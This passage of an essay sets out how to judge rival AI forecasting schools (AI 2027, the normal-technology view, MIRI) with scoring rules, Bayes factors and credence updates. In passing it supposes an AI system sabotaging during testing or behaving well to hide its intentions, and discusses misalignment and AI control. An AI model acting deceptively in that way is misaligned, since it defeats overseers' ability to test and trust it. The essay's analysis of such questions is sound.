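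So it is fair to hold them to their claims that economic transformation will take decades and that people can control AI without first aligning it, which they say "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. A mathematical breakthrough or the lack of a scenario for 2040 shouldn't count against them.

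Adoption figures are harder to use. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss a survey in which most American doctors reported using AI, because the figure includes transcribing dictated notes. In 2024 only about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor say what matters is how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Their objection to the survey is sensible, but a similar one could be made to almost any adoption figure, so a judge should get them to name a measure and a threshold before the next survey comes out.

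### A scenario that was never a median forecast

*AI 2027* has the opposite problem. It contains hundreds of details that could turn out wrong, and a critic can easily fault it for predictions it never made.

Much of the confusion is about the predicted year, which can be a mode or a median. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by AI Futures Project early in 2026, defines the modal year as the single most likely year for a milestone, and the median as the date by which the milestone has a 50 per cent chance of having happened. The two can be far apart. At the start of 2026, a forecaster might give artificial general intelligence (AGI) an 8 per cent chance of arriving that year, 15 per cent in 2027, 12 in 2028, 9 in 2029, 7 in 2030, 6 in 2031 and 5 in 2032, with the remaining 38 per cent for later or never. The mode is 2027 but the median is 2030,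 and the forecaster sees a 77 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

Several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their forecast, but they compared different kinds of estimate. The Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old modal year with the date that the team's new computer model gives when every input is set to its median. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario appeared in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's went from 2031 to the start of 2035. The authors now expected AGI later, but the newspapers' comparisons could not show how much later. The authors admit that they hadn't reported their old medians or new modes very prominently.

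The team is also partly to blame for the misreading because of the year it chose. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing and had slipped to 2028 by the launch. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on the blog Astral Codex Ten, they kept 2027 because it was still his mode and "because it would be annoying to change".

The details need to be judged differently, because a reader should expect some of them to be wrong. If a story contains twenty independent details, each 80 per cent likely, about four will be wrong on average, and the chance that all twenty are right is about 1 per cent. Some details in *AI 2027* were much less likely than 80 per cent. Lifland said on AXRP that the team thought the particular goals acquired by the scenario's AI systems were perhaps 10 or 20 per cent likely, and chose them only because it had forced itself to be specific.

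A path made up of the most likely next step at every point will also tend to include too few strange events, as Lifland himself pointed out. Suppose something very strange has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every time, even though the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent. The team tried to correct for this, but Lifland thinks they probably didn't go far enough.

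A judge can fairly hold the authors to the points they say they tried to get right: the rough timing, according to their published medians, the misalignment of the AI systems, and the degree of government involvement. The same goes for the speed of the intelligence explosion. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to far surpassing humans in about a year. If AI did nearly all the coding at a leading company and research there was only slightly faster three years later, that would be strong evidence against the central idea, regardless of the year in which it happened. But a judge can't count the later steps as failures before the earlier ones have happened.

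### Which excuses are legitimate

Experts have ways to explain away failed forecasts. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that professional observers of world politics tended to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way when it threatened their theory ("I was not almost wrong"), and to accept it when it rescued one of their forecasts ("I was almost right"). Both tendencies were strongest in experts who preferred simple, settled answers. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, has a longer list of defences, including three that CXO Advisory summarises as "off on timing, close call, bad luck". Experts who relied on such defences kept most of their confidence after a failure. But a convenient excuse can still be true, so each kind needs its own test.

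"Only the timing was off" is an acceptable defence if the forecaster updates the forecast for the time that has passed. The imaginary forecaster above gave a 23 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, ruling out those years moves the median from 2030 to 2032 without any change of mind, so a receding date is not in itself a sign of evasion. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than two years in nine months, which is more than the passage of time can account for. He had changed his mind, and the team presents it that way. His earlier forecasts had moved in the other direction, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. The defence is illegitimate when the forecaster never says how long a delay would be too long, or when speed was the main point. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, could not use it if AI transformed the economy by 2032, because speed is central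 to their view.

A forecaster who says a failed prediction almost came true has to give evidence of how close it came, and has to treat their own correct predictions that almost failed the same way. Experts who in 1988 expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could point out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 might have succeeded. That may be true, but then the experts who expected the party to fall were nearly wrong, and they could just as easily have denied it.

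A school's claim that it was unlucky can be tested only over many forecasts. In Tetlock's research, experts who said they were 80 per cent sure were right only about half the time, which bad luck can't explain.

The best defence of a failed forecast is that one of its conditions was not met, but the forecaster must have stated that condition beforehand. For example, the AI Futures Project announced in 2026 that its dates assume regulation will not slow AI development. If regulation does slow it, the group has a fair excuse for forecasts made after that announcement and a weaker one for earlier forecasts.

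Some experts instead defend their wrong forecast as the right mistake to make, since it is better to warn too much than too little. They may be right about which error does more harm, but the forecast was still wrong.

### What had MIRI predicted?

A long dispute over MIRI's old writings shows how hard it is to work out afterwards what a school predicted. By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was following everyday instructions sensibly and answering moral questions reasonably. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's leaders think alignment somewhat easier than they had. MIRI's early thought experiments often featured wishes granted too literally, with disastrous results. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building,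 a wish that could be granted by throwing her out of it. Soares had shown an audience the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI.

Barnett's argument was about value specification, which means writing down an explicit function that people can consult and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. He thought MIRI had presented this as hard and GPT-4 had come close to doing it. He quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". His argument is easy to misread as being about whether an AI understands human values or cares about them. He agreed that MIRI had never doubted that an AI would understand them, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

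Yudkowsky answered, in a comment on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. Another defender remarked that you could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves part of the alignment problem. Soares argued that answers to everyday dilemmas don't reveal which goals would remain safe if a superintelligence pursued them with all its power. In 2024 Yudkowsky raised and rejected the suspicion that these replies were "post-hoc excuses". He wrote that in 2007 he would have said that a superintelligence could obviously predict how people would want the woman rescued.

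The old texts partly support each side. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett himself quotes says that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal must still somehow be built to pursue it, so MIRI's emphasis on caring predates GPT-4. But MIRI listed specification as a problem too, and Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that its use of the term had probably been confusing. GPT-4 therefore counts against a part of MIRI's case that Soares put at less than a fifth of the problem. Bensinger also conceded a clearer mistake, that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early. This matters because one reason for pessimism was that an AI might understand human values only once it was already dangerous. Engineers now have systems that understand a good deal and can try to train them to act on it.

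The dispute stalled because MIRI had not written down how capable an AI would have to be before it became disastrously literal. A commenter asked Yudkowsky whether his theory would be contradicted by a model that could match a person in the top 1 per cent at long computer-based tasks, generally did what people meant, and let them shut it down or alter it. Answering that would be more useful than further study of what he meant in 2007. Barnett, too, wrote that MIRI's present arguments matter far more than its old ones. He had also offered to correct his summary of MIRI's position if its members found it unfair. If he had asked them to approve it before publishing, the discussion might have spent less time on a claim he wasn't making.

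### A template for two schools

The table applies the steps to the two schools with the most detailed published statements. The thresholds in the third row are proposals, since neither team has set one. Both teams should have the chance to correct them before anyone uses them. AGI here means AI that at least matches top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks.

| | Imminent-superintelligence school | Normal-technology school |
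|---|---|---|
| Core claim | AI that does AI research will speed it up enough to carry AI far past humans within a few years | AI changes society through deployment, which obstacles outside the technology keep slow |
| Supporting assumptions | Computing power keeps growing; skill at coding leads to skill at research; governments cause little delay | Laws, habits and organisations change at roughly their historical pace; people can control AI without aligning it |
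| Would count heavily against it | AI does nearly all coding at a leading company, and three years later research there is less than twice as fast | AI does most of the work of several large professions within five years of becoming able to |
| Dated forecast | AGI by the end of 2030 (Kokotajlo) or the start of 2035 (Lifland), as of January 2026 | 2027 looks much like 2025; transformation takes decades |
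| Probability | 50 per cent by those dates | None given; "median outcome" implies about 50 per cent for slower change |
| Would not count against it | 2027 ends without superintelligence; minor details of the scenario are wrong | A model makes a mathematical breakthrough; nobody has written a scenario for 2040 |

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that 2027 will look like 2025. If they are right, their view would gain little support, in Meehl's sense, because Kokotajlo and Lifland also thought that AGI would probably arrive after 2027. If they are wrong, the failure would count heavily against their view.

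Before accepting an excuse from one school, the judge should imagine the other school offering it. "That isn't what we meant by superintelligence" is the same excuse as "that isn't what we meant by diffusion", and neither is acceptable unless the school defined the term beforehand. A less obvious excuse is that governments did or didn't follow a school's advice. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so after a catastrophe they could say that governments had ignored the prescription. MIRI could likewise explain a safe outcome by saying that governments had heeded its warning. A judge who accepts either excuse must be willing to accept the other, and should ask both schools for the same kind of evidence.

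## Score forecasts and see how little one event can say

Once a school has attached a probability and a date to a prediction, a judge can grade it with a scoring rule, which turns the stated probability and the actual result into a number. Counting hits and misses doesn't work, because a forecast of 60 per cent is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. Some scoring rules are seriously flawed because forecasters can improve their scores by stating probabilities they don't believe.

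### Proper scoring rules

Weather forecasters met this problem first. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were often tempted to ignore the weather and play the scoring system. Brier's remedy was to square the gap between the forecast and the result. If r is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

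Brier score = (r − o)².

The judge averages this over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. (Brier's original formula also added the squared gap for the event not happening, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.)

The other common rule uses the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

log score = log₂(probability given to what happened).

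The log score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and a forecaster who leads by one bit gave the actual result twice the probability that the rival did. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) traces the score back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. They are also strictly proper, because any other report has a worse expected score. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects a penalty of

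p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when r equals p. For the log score, the expected value is p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r), which is also highest when r equals p.

Some simple scoring rules lack this property. Suppose the judge uses the plain gap between forecast and result instead of its square. A forecaster who believes that a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for saying so, but only 0.20 for forecasting zero. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.16 for the honest forecast and 0.20 for zero, so the forecaster does better to be honest. With the plain gap, everyone whose credence is below one half does best to forecast zero. Two people who believe 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent would then submit the same forecast, and the judge could not tell them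 apart.

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in people who want a good average score. Someone who wants to finish first among a hundred contestants, or to become famous for one spectacular prediction, may still do better by exaggerating. The judge should also compare scores only on the same questions, because a school that picks its own can earn an excellent average by picking easy ones. Gneiting and Raftery point out that some seasons and places are easier to forecast than others, and the same must be true of topics in AI.

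### Calibration and discrimination

A good average score reflects two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often the events happen. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

Brier describes a set of 85 rain forecasts that discriminated between wet and dry periods but were poorly calibrated. It rained 7 per cent of the time when the stated chance was below 20 per cent, and only half the time when the stated chance was 80 per cent or more. Because the forecasts were badly overconfident at the top of the scale but still separated wet periods from dry ones, Brier advised adjusting the scale.

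The opposite failing, being calibrated but uninformative, is harder to repair. Where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Brier worked through ten occasions on which it rained three times. On his 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, this constant forecast scores 0.42 and the meteorologists' actual forecasts score 0.19.

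If a school expects every AI milestone too early but gets the order right, a judge can correct its dates, much as Brier's forecasters could have corrected their scale. If it gets the order wrong, its account of what leads to what is probably mistaken, and adjusting the dates won't fix that.

### One century as a test

In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group of people concerned about AI put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at a median of 20 per cent, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The log scores for both possible outcomes are easy to calculate in advance.

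| Result by 2100 | Concerned (20%) | Sceptical (0.12%) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | −0.32 bits | −0.002 bits | Sceptics by 0.32 bits, a ratio of 1.25 |
| Catastrophe | −2.32 bits | −9.70 bits | Concerned by 7.4 bits, a ratio of 167 |

Each ratio is one group's probability for the result divided by the other's. For example, the sceptics gave a 99.88 per cent chance that no catastrophe would happen and the concerned gave 80 per cent, so the ratio for that result is 99.88 / 80, or about 1.25. This ratio is called the Bayes factor, and it also determines how far an observer should change their mind. The two ratios are so unequal because both groups thought a century without a catastrophe was more likely, but only the concerned gave a catastrophe a substantial probability.

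Each group can also use its own forecast to calculate its expected lead. The concerned expect to lead by 0.2 × 7.38 − 0.8 × 0.32, or about 1.2 bits. The sceptics expect to lead by 0.9988 × 0.32 − 0.0012 × 7.38, or about 0.3 bits. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, both figures are positive whenever the two forecasts differ. Both groups should therefore be happy to enter the contest, so their willingness is no evidence of who is right.

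The sceptics are almost certain that they will win by a little. The concerned give themselves a one-in-five chance of winning, and they come out ahead on average only because that win would be so large.

A judge who wants odds of 20 to 1 before declaring one group right needs that group to lead by log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. One quiet century gives the sceptics 0.32 bits. If we could rerun the century in independent worlds, the sceptics would need 14 quiet ones in a row to reach 20 to 1.

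### How many questions it takes

This century will happen only once, so a judge has to find other questions and add up the results. Adding log scores is a sound way to do this. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that the summed difference between two forecasters' log scores is the quantity used in the likelihood ratio test. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no other test with the same false alarm rate is better at telling two fully specified hypotheses apart.

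Suppose that on each question one school says 60 per cent and the other says 40, and that the first school's probabilities are correct. Its lead grows on average by

0.6 × log₂(60/40) + 0.4 × log₂(40/60) = 0.117 bits

per question. To reach 4.3 bits takes about 37 questions. If the schools say 80 and 20 per cent instead, the average gain is 1.2 bits and about four questions are enough. Tripling the gap between the schools, from 20 points to 60, cuts the number of questions roughly tenfold.

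These are averages, and luck still matters. After 37 questions of the first kind, the school with the correct probabilities would be behind about one time in nine. In the second case, a school that wins three of the four questions has odds of 16 to 1 in its favor, and one that wins all four has odds of 256 to 1.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about AI usually aren't. For example, OpenAI's revenue, Anthropic's revenue and Nvidia's chip sales all depend on how much companies spend on AI. If spending collapses, a school that expected growth will get all three forecasts wrong because of one mistake.

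Statisticians have a rough formula for how much correlated cases are worth. If any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, together they count for about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 37 questions are worth about eight. Worse, the total can never pass 1/ρ, which is ten here, so even a thousand such questions would not do the work of 37 independent ones. The judge would do better to look for questions about different parts of the dispute than to collect more of the same kind.

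There is also an exact solution, though it requires more work from the forecasters. The judge asks each school for its probability on the second question given the answer to the first. Suppose the first school gives OpenAI and Anthropic each a 60 per cent chance of reaching their revenue figures, and the second school gives each 40 per cent. If the judge treated the results as independent, two successes would favour the first school by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. But once they know that OpenAI has succeeded, the schools might give Anthropic 90 and 85 per cent. The second success would then add almost nothing, and the combined ratio would be only about 1.6 to 1.

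### Rare events and confident errors

The Brier and log scores usually rank forecasters in much the same order when probabilities are moderate, but they differ more near zero and one. Suppose one person gives a disaster a chance of one in a thousand, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.999998. Their log scores are about −10 and −20 bits, so the second person does far worse. On the catastrophe question above, the Brier score after a disaster would be 0.64 for the concerned and 0.998 for the sceptics, a much smaller gap than the ratio of 167 between their probabilities.

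Gneiting and Raftery connect this to the decisions people base on forecasts. A government that would act once a risk reaches 1 per cent has a threshold of 0.01, while someone choosing between two equally bad mistakes has a threshold of 0.5. The Brier score gives equal weight to errors around every threshold. The log score gives a threshold q a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), so errors around 1 per cent count about 25 times as much as errors around 50 per cent. The log score is therefore the better choice for catastrophes, where a small probability can justify an expensive precaution.

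However, its penalty is infinite if someone gives an event zero probability and the event happens, and no number of later successes can make up for that. Even a finite penalty can decide a whole contest, which is worrying if the question was badly worded or the forecaster mistyped a figure. A judge can set a minimum probability beforehand, but this hides any real disagreement below that minimum. A simpler precaution is to publish the total with and without the question that affected it most.

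Neither rule will quickly expose a forecaster who always says that nothing will happen. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of striking each year. One forecaster says 1 per cent every year, and a rival says zero. The rival scores slightly better in every year without a disaster, and there is about an even chance that none will strike in the first 69 years. When the disaster comes, the log score gives the rival an infinite penalty. The Brier penalty is 1 for the rival and 0.98 for the accurate forecaster, a gap so small that about 200 years without a disaster would offset it.

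The percentage of correct forecasts can be misleading when the event is rare. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the dispute that followed when John Finley reported in 1884 that more than 95 per cent of his tornado forecasts had been correct. The exact figure was 96.6 per cent, but critics soon noticed that he would have reached 98.2 per cent by never forecasting a tornado. Yet his forecasts were useful, because they gave some warning of tornadoes, and never forecasting one would have given none. *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives an odds ratio of about 45, which means that the odds of a tornado were about 45 times as high when he forecast one as when he didn't.

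The public tends to make the opposite mistake and examine forecasts only after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists to prison for failing to warn the public, and they were acquitted only in 2015. When forecasts are judged this way, a forecaster does best by always predicting disaster, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

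They demonstrated this with a simulation in which one forecaster used all the available information about a random quantity, and another, the "extremist", used the same information but shifted every forecast far upwards. Over all 10,000 cases, the first had an average log penalty of 1.22 and the extremist 5.90, where lower is better. Over the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the first had 2.30 and the extremist 1.88, so the worse forecaster appeared better. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* describes the incentive, which is that a false alarm carries no penalty if nobody checks it.

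*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that the bias appears as soon as a judge sorts forecasts by what happened. Experts still make this mistake. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) criticises recent comparisons of weather models for scoring forecasts only in cases where an extreme event occurred.

A judge can avoid the bias by grouping forecasts by the probability the forecaster stated. If an AI agent causes a large blackout, journalists will find somebody who predicted it. The judge should then collect all of that person's disaster forecasts, including those for years in which nothing happened, and check how often the predicted disasters in each group occurred.

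### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, thinks that all such scores measure the wrong thing. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. This is consistent because the size of each move matters as well as its probability. If the market has a 90 per cent chance of rising by 1 and a 10 per cent chance of falling by 20, a forecast of "up" is right nine times out of ten, but anyone who bets on it loses 1.1 on average. Taleb's real example is the bank Morgan Stanley, which correctly foresaw a fall in American property prices in 2007 but lost $10 billion because its bets would profit from a mild fall and lose from a severe one.

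The problem is worst for quantities with fat tails, such as deaths in wars and pandemics, where a few enormous cases account for much of the total. Multiplying the chance that losses pass some threshold by the size of the threshold underestimates the expected loss from a disaster, because it ignores how far beyond the threshold losses may go. Taleb calculates that if losses are distributed like wealth in a society where a fifth of the people own four fifths of it, the true figure is more than seven times that estimate. The Brier score doesn't reflect this error, because it counts a loss just past the threshold and a loss a thousand times larger as the same event.

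Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo went further in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), calling superforecasting a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the research aimed to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon, not to measure extreme risks. Its designers chose events they thought had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions, the programme's average Brier scores were 25 to 70 per cent lower than its competitors'.

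Tetlock and his co-authors also argue that Taleb needs probabilities as much as anyone. Taleb's group accepts that some warnings are frivolous, but it cannot dismiss them without judging them improbable. If it dismissed none, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and his co-authors ask what a prudent American president would have done in autumn 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic had risen from 1 to 10 per cent. But they concede that the benefit of superforecasting methods probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how fast.

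In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied that skill at estimating the chance of passing a threshold gives "no information" about the expected loss beyond it. They also doubted that refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 per cent would change any practical decision. The two sides also disagree about a paper their leaders wrote together, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013). Tetlock says that it presented the two approaches as complementary, and Taleb says that it did the opposite.

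Taleb is right that a good probability score doesn't show that a forecaster understands how bad things could get, but "no information" is too strong. Expected loss depends on both probability and size, and the size of human extinction is nearly fixed, so most of the disagreement is about its probability. The objection is stronger for the smaller questions that a judge can score. If a question asks whether AI-assisted cyberattacks will cause at least $1 billion of damage in a year, a school may get the probability right and still not know that the damage could reach $500 billion.

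Multiplying the score by the damage to fix this would make the rule improper. If the judge makes the Brier penalty ten times as heavy whenever a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who believes the probability is 20 per cent gets the best expected score by reporting 71 per cent. A better method is to ask each school for the probability of damage above $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion, and then apply the log score to the range in which the damage falls. A school that had thought only about the first threshold would then score very badly if the damage reached $1 trillion.

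## Turn observations into a change of credence

After scoring two schools' forecasts, a judge can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how far the result should change anyone's mind. The rule is simplest when written in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20 per cent, for example, means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4.

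### Bayes' rule in odds form

Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, write the rule as

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

The odds someone should hold after an observation (the posterior odds) are the odds they held before it (the prior odds) multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is one school's probability for the observation divided by its rival's. If one school gave an event a probability of 60 per cent and the other gave it 30, the Bayes factor is 2 when the event happens. Someone who thought the two schools equally likely to be right should now hold odds of 2 to 1 on the first, a credence of 67 per cent. Someone who began with a credence of 10 per cent in the first school should move to about 18.

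Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log₂(Bayes factor) = log₂(first school's probability) − log₂(second school's probability).

Both terms on the right are log scores, so a school's lead in bits is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. A lead of one bit doubles the odds. A lead in Brier score doesn't convert to odds this way, which is another reason to prefer the log score here.

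As a rough guide, Kass and Raftery suggest treating a factor below 3 as hardly worth mentioning, one between 20 and 150 as strong evidence, and one above 150 as very strong. These labels depend on the setting. For criminal trials, Kass and Raftery cite an argument that a court should convict on forensic evidence alone only if that evidence brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1.

The sceptical group's 0.12 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is odds of 1 to 832, and the concerned group's 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. Moving from the first to the second requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 832/4, or 208. That is about 7.7 bits, or nearly eight independent observations that are each twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. A sceptic who agrees that an alarming result is one such observation should therefore move only from 0.12 to 0.24 per cent, and it would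 be wrong to call so small a change stubborn.

### Where starting credences come from

Bayes' rule doesn't set the starting credence. The sceptics derive theirs mostly from base rates, such as how rarely a new technology has caused a disaster on this scale. The default-catastrophe school derives its own from an argument about what a superintelligence with unknown goals would do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians accept any starting credences that are consistent with each other, while objective Bayesians add further rules. The best known is the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Its results can depend on how we describe those possibilities. Suppose we know only that a square's sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If we give equal credence to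 equal ranges of length, the chance that the sides are under 2 centimetres is one third. If we instead give equal credence to equal ranges of area, which runs from 1 to 16 square centimetres, the chance is 3/15, or one fifth.

MIRI's claim that most possible goals would be bad for humans has a similar weakness if someone reads it as a probability, because the result depends on how we count goals and training doesn't pick among them evenly. The base rate likewise depends on the choice of reference class.

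Subjective Bayesians hope that shared evidence will eventually make people's credences converge, and some theorems support this hope. But the theorems concern the long run, which the encyclopedia notes might be too long. It is certainly too long to wait when a catastrophe may come within decades.

A fair judge can still report the Bayes factor separately from anyone's starting credence. Evidence with a factor of 10 would move a sceptic from 0.12 to 1.2 per cent and a concerned person from 20 to 71 per cent. They would remain far apart, but both could accept the factor. If they also disagree about the factor, the judge has found a second dispute that isn't about base rates.

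The judge can also treat the argument from mechanism as evidence and ask how often such arguments turn out to be wrong. Suppose that 95 per cent of truly catastrophic technologies would attract an argument as convincing as the one about AI, and that 5 per cent of harmless ones would too. The argument's existence then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 19, which raises the probability from 0.12 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. For the probability to reach 20 per cent, only about one harmless technology in 220 could attract an argument that convincing. A sceptic will say that history contains too many persuasive predictions of catastrophe for the rate to be that low. A member of the default-catastrophe school will answer that we should check the steps of this argument instead of counting the failures of others. That dispute is more useful than one about whether to start from 0.12 or 20 per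 cent.

### What vagueness and patches cost

The members of a school hold different versions of its account, so the school makes no single prediction. The probability of an observation under a school is the average of the observation's probabilities under each version, weighted by how plausible each version was beforehand. Kass and Raftery stress that the calculation uses this average, not the probability under the best-fitting version.

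A vague forecast reduces a school's risk of giving the actual outcome a very low probability, but it also limits how much credit the school can gain. Suppose one school spreads its forecast for some milestone evenly over ten years, with 10 per cent on each. Another puts 55 per cent on 2028 and 5 per cent on each of the other nine. If the milestone arrives in 2028, the odds shift toward the bold school by a factor of 5.5. If it arrives in any of the other nine years, they shift toward the vague school by a factor of only 2.

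The same average puts a price on a patch, the kind of adjustment that Lakatos and Meehl tried to regulate. Suppose tax advisers hand nearly all their work to AI within three years of its becoming able to do it. The standard version of the normal-technology account gave this 2 per cent. A variant, in which lightly regulated desk work is an exception, gave it 90 per cent, but before the event the school's members thought the variant only 5 per cent likely. The school's probability is then

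0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.064.

If a rival had given the event a 50 per cent chance, the event counts against the school by about 8 to 1. A defender who quotes only the variant's 90 per cent would claim a factor of 1.8 in the school's favour. The members would be right to adopt the variant, which now accounts for 70 per cent of the school's remaining credibility, but adopting it doesn't cancel the loss. If they had thought the variant 50 per cent likely beforehand, the school would have lost almost nothing, though it would also have gained less if adoption had been slow. All these figures are invented.

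A serious objection to this method is that the average depends heavily on how widely a school spreads its probability, even when the spread barely affects what its members would conclude after seeing the data. A school that expects AI revenue to grow by anything from nothing to threefold gives a hundred times more probability to any result in that range than a school that allows growth up to 300-fold. Yet after a few years of revenue figures, the two would make nearly the same forecasts. A judge can reduce the problem by getting the ranges from the schools in advance and repeating the calculation with wider and narrower ones to see whether the verdict changes.

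### Facts that everyone already knew

Schools also claim support from facts that were known before they formed. The standard example is an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than fifty years when Einstein found in 1915 that his new theory implied it. He became more confident in the theory, and surely he was right to. But by Bayes' rule, it seems the fact should not have changed his confidence. He was already certain of it, and if everyone gives a fact a probability of 1, its Bayes factor is 1.

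One reply is that Einstein did learn something in 1915, which was that his theory implied the old data. The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga argues that the probabilities in such reasoning are degrees of support, not degrees of anyone's belief, so it doesn't matter that Einstein already knew about Mercury. The philosopher Deborah Mayo goes further in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence* (2017), where she argues that Mercury's orbit was good evidence because it had been known for so long and every earlier explanation had been contrived to fit it.

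A judge can therefore ask how probable the school's account would make the fact to someone who didn't already know it, and whether the school had to adjust the account to fit. Einstein didn't adjust his theory to match Mercury's orbit. Accounts of AI are much less precise than theories of gravity, and the schools chose them already knowing the recent past. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen several years of slow adoption before they published in 2025, and the *AI 2027* team had seen several years of rapid progress, so neither school should get much credit for explaining those years. Hindsight bias also makes it hard for the judge to estimate reliably how probable an account made a fact the judge already knows.

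Double counting evidence is a related mistake. Someone whose credence is 20 per cent partly because chatbots improved so fast should not then raise it to 30 per cent for the same reason.

### Changes of mind that can be predicted

If someone expects next year's evidence to make them more worried, they should be more worried now. The reason is a simple identity. For any claim H and any observation E,

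P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

A person's credence today is the average of the credences they might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone with a credence of 20 per cent thinks the next safety test is equally likely to go badly or well. If a bad result would raise their credence to 30 per cent, a good result has to lower it to 10 per cent.

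People arguing about AI commonly count opposite observations as support for the same view. A commentator might treat sabotage by an AI system during testing as a sign of danger, and good behaviour as a sign that the system is hiding its intentions. At most one of these observations can raise the credence that the system is dangerous. A sceptic makes the same mistake by treating a failed AI product as proof of hype and a successful one as proof that AI is an ordinary useful technology.

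The identity concerns the average change in credence, not the most likely one. A person who gives catastrophe a 20 per cent chance this century should expect to become slightly less worried in most years, because there is a small chance each year that they will become much more worried.

### When every listed school may be wrong

If a judge divides all their credence between two schools, one must gain whenever the other loses, even when both did badly. The judge can avoid this by reserving some credence for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed schools is right.

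Suppose a judge gives 40 per cent credence to each of two schools and 20 per cent to the catch-all hypothesis that neither is right. Then an event occurs that both schools thought only 5 per cent likely. The Bayes factor between the schools is 1, so a judge who compared only those two would not change their credences. But if the event was 50 per cent likely under the catch-all, multiplying each credence by the likelihood gives 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 for each school and 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 for the catch-all. Dividing by the total of 0.14 lowers each school to 14 per cent and raises the catch-all to 71 per cent.

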